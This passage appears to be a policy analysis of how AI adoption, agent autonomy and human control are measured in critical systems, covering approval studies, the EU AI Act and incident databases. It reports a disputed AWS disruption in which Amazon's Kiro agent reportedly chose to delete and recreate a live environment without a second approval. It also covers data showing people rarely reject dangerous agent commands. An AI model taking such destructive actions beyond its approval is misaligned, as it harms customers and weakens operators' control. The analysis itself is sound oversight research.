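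The Financial Stability Board mentions one promising method, which is to study what happens during AI outages. In a working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage has much the same effect as deliberately withholding the AI's suggestions, so it gives a better measure of depth than asking firms how important AI is to them. But the outages were not randomly assigned. ChatGPT might be more likely to fail on days when news leads investors and everyone else to use it more, and trading would be unusual on those days anyway.

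### A quarter of businesses and half of employees

Even estimates of how widely AI is used depend on what a survey asks. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16 percent used it daily.

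Both results can be right, because one is a share of businesses and the other is a share of people. For example, an economy might have 90 businesses with five employees each and ten with 500 each. If 16 of the small businesses and nine of the large ones use AI, then 25 percent of businesses use it, and those businesses employ 84 percent of all workers. If 63 percent of their workers use AI themselves, those users make up 53 percent of all workers.

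A survey's wording also affects how much AI use it counts. The Financial Stability Board wrote in 2025 that the Census survey asked whether a business was using AI to produce goods or services. A bakery owner who used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could truthfully answer no for the business, but tell Gallup yes. The manager who fills in the form might also not know that an employee uses AI, as with the engineers who use unapproved chatbots in industrial plants.

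The surveys also cover different periods. The Census question concerned current use, while Gallup's broader figure includes people who asked a chatbot for help a few times in a year. Only about three in ten of Gallup's users used AI every day. In a critical system, frequency of use is not a reliable guide to importance, since an operator might consult an AI just twice a year, during emergencies.

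Surveys of British finance disagree even more, and a supervisor could find a published source for an adoption rate of 21, 75 or 99 percent. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, alongside the 75 percent from the Bank of England and FCA. The first figure includes estate agents as well as banks. Across the economy, larger firms were also more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI, so a sample with many small firms would give a lower figure. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that 99 percent of UK financial firms use AI, according to a 2026 survey by Finastra, which sells software to banks.

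Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes the average number of AI technologies per business as the depth of AI use, and found that it changed little between September 2023 and June 2026. This differs from depth of adoption as defined in the first section, because a company with five AI tools for marketing would score higher than one with a single model that approves every loan. The ONS also asks how many employees use AI in their daily work, but larger businesses are much more likely to report that they are unsure.

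### Two sectors with the same breadth

A figure for the breadth of AI adoption can leave out a lot, as two imaginary payment sectors show. Each sector has 100 companies, 80 of which use AI, and every company handles one million payments a day.

In sector A, most of those companies use AI only to write emails and summarise documents. Four let it decide which payments to block as fraudulent, each using a different model. In sector B, all 80 let AI decide which payments to block. Sixty share one model, and the other 20 each have their own. Suppose every model has a 1 percent chance per year of a faulty update that blocks all payments for a day.

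| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI | 80% | 80% |
| Companies whose AI decides which payments to block | 4% | 80% |
| Blocked payments per year, on average | 40,000 | 800,000 |
| Payments that the worst single update would block | 1 million | 60 million |

The expected harm is 20 times as high in sector B because of depth, as 20 times as many companies let AI make the decision. Concentration does not affect the average, but it explains the worst case. If all 80 companies in sector B had separate models, one faulty update would stop only 1 percent of the day's payments instead of 60 percent. Customers could probably manage with another card if 1 percent of payments stopped, but many could not if 60 percent did.

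Human control could reduce the damage in either sector. If staff in sector B noticed the fault and switched to a simple fixed rule within an hour, the worst update would block about 2.5 million payments instead of 60 million, assuming that payments arrive evenly through the day. Surveyors who asked only whether each company used AI would miss this too. They would need to ask how many payments the AI decides, which underlying model it uses and how long staff took to replace the AI in their last drill. Companies could answer the first question from their transaction logs, but many would have to ask a supplier about the second, and some could not answer the third because they had never run a drill.

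## AI agents in cloud services: measured autonomy and disputed outages

The cloud companies that many banks depend on have begun to let AI agents change their systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can see much of what agents built on them do. Its records show human control in more detail than most accident reports do, but they don't show whether the person who approved an action read the request.

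Cloud services are critical systems because so many other services run on them. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted Zoom, Reddit and the payment app Venmo, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). It lasted about 15 hours. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so a cloud failure this large can happen without an AI agent.

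### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. The examples below use a hypothetical agent that removes servers a company no longer needs.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | An engineer picks a server and tells the agent to shut it down |
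| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over the agent's part | The engineer checks the payment servers while the agent checks the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent draws up a list and asks which projects will restart soon |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only if it is stuck, or needs a password or an approval | The agent removes idle servers but asks before deleting customer data |
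| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch | The agent removes servers and data while the engineer reads the log |

Level 4 covers a wide range of human control, depending on which actions need the user's approval. The user is in the loop for those actions and at most on the loop for the rest. An agent that asks before every deletion and one that asks only for passwords could both be at level 4.

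The scale does not always measure human control, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. If one agent gives orders to a second, the second could be at level 1 with no person involved.

They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. It is probably safer than a level 2 agent that can delete a database.

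The names of the roles can also confuse people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user and the agent leads. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried Feng's levels in a draft survey, but participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale.

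### One agent at several levels

An AI agent may ask for approval at one step and then work alone for most of an hour, whereas an aircraft system usually has the same division of roles between person and machine on every flight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most operated across a range. Within one product, ordinary chat could be at level 1 and a long research task at levels 3 to 5. Some business agents were at level 1 or 2 while a person was designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once in use, when an incoming email or a database change could trigger them.

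The researchers used public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behavior. They found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, all four of which could run by themselves. If these four really cannot be stopped, they give people less control than level 5, which includes an off switch.

The level also depends on who is using the agent. Wu and colleagues asked 203 software developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2 percent. The other 70 percent could reflect developers who vary their approach from one activity to another, or measurement error. The fact that a company uses a certain agent for testing is therefore weak evidence of how closely anyone supervises it.

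### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifying body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

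For such tests, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a helper gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent reaches that success rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure could understate the autonomy of some of the most dangerous agents. An agent that never asks permission and often makes mistakes would need a lot of help to reach the target, so it could receive a low autonomy level even though nobody would be checking it in normal use. The procedure also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' own argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A better measure would count the consequential actions an agent takes without asking, whether or not they succeed.

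Users can also change an agent's autonomy level after certification. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users of the company's coding agent had at some time switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A certificate that gives the highest possible level would have to assume the most permissive setting, so a company that checks every action would get the same grade as one that checks none.

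### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's February 2026 study avoids part of this problem by grading individual actions instead of whole agents. Its main sample was 998,481 "tool calls", single actions such as editing a file, by agents that customers had built on Claude. Claude itself scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores:

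| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic did not define each point on the scales, so the scores are useful only for comparing actions. Even the comparisons can be odd, since trading cryptocurrency scored only half a point riskier than sending meeting reminders. The researchers could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

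About 73 percent of actions in the sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The irreversible share is low partly because agents do so many trivial things. If an agent reads 499 files and then permanently deletes a customer database, only 0.2 percent of its actions are irreversible. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm. A company can restore a payment service after a day, but a customer may already have missed a rent payment.

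People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, which are harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of these stretches grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of stretches compared with 5 percent for newer users.

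Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and start monitoring the agent, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. Users were supplying missing information or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help. New users may also interrupt less because they can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval. People who complete 750 sessions within months of signing up may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start.

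The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the actions in the main sample were software engineering, which is relatively easy to supervise because people can test code before using it. Claude scored the actions for human involvement, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a human in the loop where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, though it could not see later reviews outside its own systems.

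### What an approval is worth

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate does not by itself show carelessness. But when the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. They may have paid more attention to plans, or plans may have contained more to disagree with.

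In an experiment on how much protection approval provides, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after at least 50 earlier requests.

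This is close to a direct measurement of c, the chance that a person catches an error in time, in the formula from the first section. Every dangerous command nominally had a human in the loop, but c was only about 0.14. A supervisor who assumed that approval would catch 90 percent of dangerous commands would have underestimated the harm by a factor of almost nine.

The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live payment system, because nothing they owned was at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for many users. An independent group should repeat the experiment with engineers working on their own systems.

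Other researchers have found signs of the same habit in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they made 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Better agents probably do not fully explain the change, because it tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But reviewers may have learned what agents do well and given them more of that work, in which case some of the extra approvals were justified.

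In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved actions without close review. Code review may miss an action such as deleting a file, because it may leave no trace in the code.

The survey's 65 developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These volunteers described their own behaviour, and 65 people cannot represent all such developers. Still, a regulator should not assume that staff read requests more closely when a failure could hurt someone.

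### The December 2025 disruption at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had played a central role in a 13-hour disruption at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to see their cloud costs. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

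Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same problem could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

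The two accounts lead to different grades for the same event:

| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The agent made a destructive choice and nobody stopped it | A person had permissions that were too broad |
| What an assessor would grade | How the agent ran on that occasion | How the agent works by default |
| User's role on Feng's scale | Observer, or close to it | Approver, or a more active role |
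| Person's place | On or out of the loop | In the loop |

Both accounts could be accurate. An agent that normally asks for approval can run without it if somebody changes the settings, and broad permissions make its mistakes more damaging. Amazon called the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", which is close to Feng and colleagues' distinction between agency and autonomy. But the permissions only made the deletion possible, and according to the press account, Kiro selected that action.

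Neither account makes clear whether the engineer saw a request to delete the environment. If the engineer read the request and agreed, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer approved it out of habit, control was nominal, although a log would record human approval. If Kiro never requested approval, the default that Amazon described did not apply. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions, so a researcher counting the event would have to choose a grade or leave it blank.

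Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing the number of harmful changes per 1,000 made by agents and by engineers with similar permissions and tasks. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. This published adoption figure cannot replace that comparison, because it covers how many developers use AI rather than how heavily they rely on it.

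The number of incidents is also disputed. Employees described a second disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

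On either account, the December disruption did much less harm than the October outage, mainly because a different service failed. A grade of human control does not measure which service fails.

### Second reviewers and proven limits

After the December event, Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. The benefit depends on whether the second person reads more carefully than the first. If each reviewer independently catches 14 percent of dangerous changes, as the testers did, two reviewers would together catch about 26 percent, or less if the second usually trusts the first.

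AWS has since announced controls that depend less on human attention. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed separate identities for agents, which could let a company give an agent narrower permissions than those of the engineer who uses it. Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) reports that another new service, Greenlight, turns a customer's rules into fixed limits and uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within them. Greenlight resembles the simple limiter that the nuclear regulators suggested putting around an AI.

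A proven limit has an advantage over an approval button because it works as well on the thousandth action as on the first. But the proof covers only the rules people write. If the billing tool's rules had allowed the agent to delete the environment, as the engineer's permissions apparently did, Greenlight could have proved that the agent was following the rules while it caused the same outage.

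## The EU AI Act's criteria and the incident records they depend on

The European Union's AI Act calls for judgements similar to those in the dispute over the AWS disruption, but about whole categories of AI rather than one event. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add to a list of high-risk uses after considering how widely people use a system, how far it acts by itself and how much harm it has already caused.

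Evidence on the last point will be hard to find for critical systems. Under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, reports of accidents in electricity and water supply go to other authorities, and public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news stories.

### The criteria for adding high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is not high-risk under this part of the Act. The Commission can add a use only if it finds that the use is at least as risky as those already listed.

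The criteria for that comparison are in Article 7(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 7*. Three of them correspond to adoption, human control and realised harm:

| Quantity | What the Commission must consider, in paraphrase | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How far people have used the system or are likely to use it | Whether to count companies, decisions or dependence on one supplier |
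| Human control | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override a harmful decision or recommendation | Whether the person has enough time and information to do so |
| Realised harm | How far use of the system has already harmed health, safety or fundamental rights | Whether to use the total harm or the rate |

The Act gives these criteria no weights or thresholds. Suppose that 1,000 water companies use an advisory tool that has contributed to three injuries, and ten companies use an autonomous controller that has caused one. The advisory tool is linked to more injuries in total, but the controller acts alone and is linked to about 33 times as many per company, although a rate based on a single injury is very uncertain. The Commission could use Article 7(2) to argue for listing either one first.

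The Act leaves the weights of its criteria open, which is defensible because nobody has the data to set them well. But this means two careful officials could both apply the law correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The Act's list includes infrastructure because of the harm that failures could cause, not because of a record of AI accidents. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's preamble, states that failures may endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity.

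Engineering standards grade risk more finely than the Act does. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) contrasts the Act's categories with IEC 61508, the functional safety standard that TR 5469 builds on. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 analyse the hazard and give each safety function one of four integrity levels, depending on how much it has to reduce the risk. The standard advises against using AI at level 2 or above. The Act has no such levels within its high-risk category, so a controller that could injure one person can have the same grade as one that could injure 10,000.

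### What counts as a safety component

Annex III covers AI in infrastructure only if it is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined the term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

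The Commission's draft guidelines also require the operator to be a "critical entity", a status under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same AI controller could therefore be high-risk at a city's water company but not at a small town's. Operators do not have to tell suppliers whether they have this status, but they can demand high-risk compliance when they buy a system.

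A supplier can also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the AI does not materially influence decisions. Two of the four grounds matter most here:

- **Narrow procedural tasks.** An AI that turns scanned inspection reports into a table of pipe ages could qualify. The European Commission would not accept one that scores or ranks the pipes, because ranking affects the engineer's later judgement.
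- **Preparatory tasks.** An AI that finds the relevant safety manual for an engineer could qualify. One that recommends what to do about a particular pipe could not.

Suppliers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies. They have to document the assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

### Human oversight as a duty

Under MIL-STD-882E, putting an operator in the loop can reduce the checking that software needs, but adding a human approval step does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a use listed in Annex III. Human involvement can support an exemption, but only as evidence that the AI's task is minor.

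Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty for every high-risk system. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, the Act allows fully automated operation but requires that systems be designed so people can oversee them. Where relevant, that includes limits the AI cannot override, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are compatible with all four oversight modes that Sharma and Pursiainen propose for infrastructure.

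Leaving human control out of the grade is reasonable because an approval step does not guarantee real control. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers rejected only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, so a rule that relaxed the requirements for systems with an approval step would often have done so where human control was only nominal. But without human control as a criterion, closely supervised and neglected systems can receive the same grade. Anyone comparing high-risk systems with accident records would therefore need a separate measure of how people had supervised them.

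### A pressure controller and a maintenance tool

Suppose a water company that is a critical entity buys two AI systems. One opens and closes valves to control the pressure in the mains. The other ranks old pipes by how urgently they need replacing, and an engineer decides which to dig up.

| Question | Pressure controller | Pipe-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a safety component? | Yes, because the wrong pressure could burst a main or let dirty water in through leaks | Disputed |
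| Could it be exempt under Article 6(3)? | No, because it controls equipment | Probably not, because it scores and ranks pipes |
| Is it high-risk? | Yes | Only if it counts as a safety component |

The controller is easier to classify. The AI Act Service Desk, a Commission website, gives an AI pressure sensor in a water network as an example of a high-risk system, and a controller has more direct influence than a sensor. The controller would still be high-risk if its supplier marketed it only as a way to save energy, because its failure would endanger people. It would also still be high-risk if an operator had to approve each valve movement.

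The Commission's guidance conflicts on whether the ranking tool is high-risk. The Service Desk treats predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines as outside the high-risk category, because other safeguards continue to work without it. According to McCann FitzGerald, however, the draft guidelines count detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if ignoring those needs could directly compromise the infrastructure. In separate draft guidance on incident reporting, the Commission describes an AI that ranks pipe replacements and delays safe water for some ethnic groups. It calls this a possible serious incident involving a high-risk system, which assumes that such a tool can be high-risk.

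A sensible test would be to ask what happens when the ranking is wrong. If inspectors still check every old pipe on a fixed schedule, they will probably find a cracked main that the AI put at the bottom of the list. If the company has dropped those inspections to save money, nobody may look at the pipe until it bursts. The software is the same in both cases, but the company depends on it much more in the second. But a supplier has to classify its product before selling it, when it may not know whether the customer will keep its inspections.

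Some of the Service Desk's other examples leave out this dependence. The Service Desk does not class a tool that warns a grid control centre of coming outages as high-risk, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. But the tool could also fail to warn of a real outage, and operators who had come to rely on it might then notice the problem too late. The Service Desk also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that errors in the forecast could affect grid stability.

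These examples are provisional. The Service Desk first published them before the July 2026 definition. The guidelines were still a draft during a consultation that ended on July 23, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

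### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The July amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III, such as water and electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Sovrano and Masetti had expected the EU to adopt IEC 61508 as an official European standard, or replace it, by 2024.

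Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a supplier sells its first pressure controller in November 2027, it can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If retraining a model counts as a significant change, a supplier might put off a useful update to avoid the rules.

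The exemption for older systems also means that their suppliers will not have to report serious incidents under the Act, so early reports will come mostly from new or redesigned systems. If those systems appear to have more accidents than older ones, the reporting rule alone could explain the difference.

### Where accident reports go

Article 73 requires the provider, the company that develops or supplies a high-risk system, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

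For most critical systems, though, the same draft leaves little to report. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The draft and the July amendments together divide the reports like this:

| Where the AI is | Where reports of physical harm or disruption go | What remains under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
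| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, road traffic management, digital infrastructure | Authorities for the resilience of essential services and for cybersecurity | Breaches of fundamental rights |
| Credit scoring, and life and health insurance, at financial firms | Financial supervisors | Breaches of fundamental rights |
| Cars, aircraft and marine equipment | Authorities under each sector's own laws | Nothing |
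| Industrial machinery | Authorities under the machinery law, which must reflect Article 73 by August 2028 | Nothing |
| Lifts and toys | Authorities under Article 73, and possibly under the sector's own law | All serious incidents |

Avoiding duplicate reports is reasonable, and the other laws can be faster, since a critical entity has to report a significant disruption within 24 hours. But those laws put the duty to report on the utility, while Article 73 puts it on the supplier. Suppose a fault in one model of pressure controller causes burst mains at 40 water companies in ten countries. Each company reports its own burst to its own authority. The supplier is best placed to see that the same fault caused all 40, but on the draft's reading, Article 73 would not require it to report them, even if someone died.

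The reports to other authorities could still help the Commission apply Article 7(2) if they recorded whether AI was involved and how people supervised it. The draft does not mention fields for this information. It says the Commission will later explain in more detail how the reporting laws relate to each other, which would be a good opportunity to add them.

Even where Article 73 applies, a disruption qualifies only if it is irreversible as well as serious, for example because it contaminates water or destroys equipment that would take years to replace. A cloud outage that stopped payments across Europe for 15 hours would not qualify on this ground if engineers then restored everything. Most software failures are reversible in this sense, so a record of irreversible disruptions would miss many events that reveal a weakness before it causes lasting damage.

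### Public incident databases

Researchers can turn to two public collections instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports. The AI Incident Database, which recorded both accounts of the AWS disruption, also relies mainly on public reports. Its numbering has passed 1,400, but that total covers AI incidents of every kind, so it is a poor measure of incidents involving infrastructure.

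The OECD's definitions are broader than the Act's. An "AI incident" includes disruptions of critical infrastructure, even reversible ones, so a 15-hour outage caused by AI would count. An event that could have led to harm but did not is an "AI hazard". Waymo's near miss at the freeway construction closure would count as a hazard, but US crash data, the best-developed record of automation accidents, do not cover such events.

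Grading human control from such sources is harder than counting events. Georgetown University's harm taxonomy, which researchers use to code cases in the AI Incident Database, has a field for the system's autonomy. Coders need to know whether someone approved the action to fill it in, but a reporter covering a flooded street may write only that "a computer error" opened a valve. Even in the well-reported AWS case, the press and Amazon gave accounts that lead to different grades.

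Two coders can also agree most of the time and still produce an unreliable field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each read the same 100 reports and grade 90 as "human in the loop" and ten as more autonomous. They give the same grade to 84, which looks like good agreement. But that could happen if both chose "in the loop" for 82 cases and agreed on only two of the autonomous ones:

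| | Second coder: in the loop | Second coder: more autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: in the loop** | 82 | 8 |
| **First coder: more autonomous** | 8 | 2 |

If both coders had graded at random in the same proportions, they would be expected to agree on 82 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A study of autonomous systems based on the first coder's ten cases would have only two cases in common with a study based on the second coder's ten.

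### Incidents without exposure

Even with better coding of incident reports, showing which level of control is safer would require knowing how much each level is used. Incident reports cannot provide this, because most systems never have an incident and so never appear in a report. Every operator would need to record the number of decisions or hours of use each year, separately for each function, level of control and model version. The version matters because an average over several versions could hide a bad update.

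The EU could ask for usage data in the plans that suppliers of high-risk systems must have for monitoring them after sale. The July amendments require the Commission to publish a template for these plans by September 2, 2027. Adding a usage field to the template would take suppliers little work if their products already count decisions. It would help less with systems that run on a utility's isolated network, where the supplier cannot see how often anyone uses them.

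### What the news covers

Collections based on news stories also depend on what journalists find interesting and what companies disclose. A robot injuring a worker is likely to make the news, but an engineer damaging a pump after following bad advice from an AI may not. If the story does appear, the company may attribute the damage to human error.

Uneven reporting can create an apparent difference in risk between levels of control where none exists. Suppose autonomous systems and advisory systems each cause 100 accidents over the same number of decisions. If journalists report 40 percent of the autonomous accidents and 5 percent of the advisory ones, a database built from their reports will contain 40 autonomous cases and five advisory ones. Even with accurate data on the number of decisions, a researcher using that database would conclude that autonomous systems are eight times as dangerous.

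The same problem affects trends. If newspapers double their coverage of AI, the number of recorded incidents can double even in a year when the number of accidents stays the same.

To correct for this, each record would have to show how the event came to be recorded, whether anyone had a legal duty to report it, and which threshold applied. A common case number would also let researchers match events in the news collections with reports to regulators. If the news collections included half of the advisory accidents in the regulators' files overall, but only a tenth of those in one country, researchers would know not to compare that country's totals with the others'. Regulators could release the results of this matching without publishing confidential reports.

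Mandatory reporting does not fully solve the problem, because utilities do not always know which of their equipment contains AI. A field with the options "AI involved", "no AI involved" and "not known" would at least stop analysts from counting unknown cases as cases without AI.

### Disagreement about the cause

People often disagree about whether an AI caused an accident, even when they agree on what happened. The European Commission proposes asking whether the harm would have occurred without the AI's malfunction. The malfunction can cause harm indirectly, as when an AI misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

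This test can identify several causes at once. Suppose an AI raises the pressure in a water main too far, a relief valve sticks, and an operator dismisses the alarm because the previous 20 were false. If preventing any one of these failures would have saved the main, all three caused the burst. The AI's supplier can blame the valve, the valve's manufacturer the operator, and the operator the AI, and each will be partly right.

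The draft makes this harder by excluding incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". The exclusion is fair to a supplier whose customer does something bizarre, but a supplier could have expected an operator to ignore an alarm after 20 false ones. The supplier also makes the initial decision about whether to report the incident. If suppliers tend to classify failures of supervision as user error, the official record will omit many of the cases that show whether human control works.

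A yes-or-no field for "caused by AI" would lose most of this information. It would be better to record the events themselves:

- what the AI recommended or did, and with which settings at the time
- what the operator could see, and how long they had before the harm became unavoidable
- what the operator did
- which other equipment failed
- whose account each of these details comes from

Investigators could then replay the event in a simulator, once with the AI and once with a conventional controller. If the main bursts in both, the AI probably made little difference. The draft already helps preserve the evidence by requiring a supplier to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation. It lists overwriting logs and updating the software as possible examples. A field for the settings in use would also have removed a major uncertainty in the AWS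 case.

### Accidents that people or AI prevented

An incident database contains cases where human control failed. If an operator notices a bad command and cancels it, there is usually no accident and no record. A researcher who looked only at accidents with a human in the loop would find that the human failed to prevent the harm in every one, and could wrongly conclude that human approval is useless.

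The number of accidents cannot show how well people catch errors either. Suppose the AI at one plant makes 100 dangerous errors a year and the operators catch 95, while the AI at another makes five and the operators catch none. Both plants have five accidents a year. Cutting operators could be disastrous at the first plant but would not change the number of accidents at the second.

AI also prevents accidents. If a pressure controller corrects ten operator mistakes a year and causes one burst main, the database will contain only the burst. To judge whether the controller reduces risk, the company needs to know about both.

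Operators could record each time a person overrides the AI and each time the AI blocks or corrects a person. Reviewers would judge which of them was right. Suppose operators overrode an AI 200 times in a year, and reviewers found that 120 overrides stopped a dangerous error and 80 interfered with a good decision. The company also needs an estimate of the dangerous errors that operators missed, including those that by luck did no harm. If a review of a random sample of accepted decisions suggests there were 30, the operators caught 120 of 150 dangerous errors, so c in the formula from the first section is 0.8. The formula leaves out the risk from the 80 mistaken overrides.

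Reviewing every decision would be too expensive, but a sample can be enough for common errors. For rare ones, a simulator is more practical, because trainers can insert a dangerous recommendation and see whether anyone rejects it.

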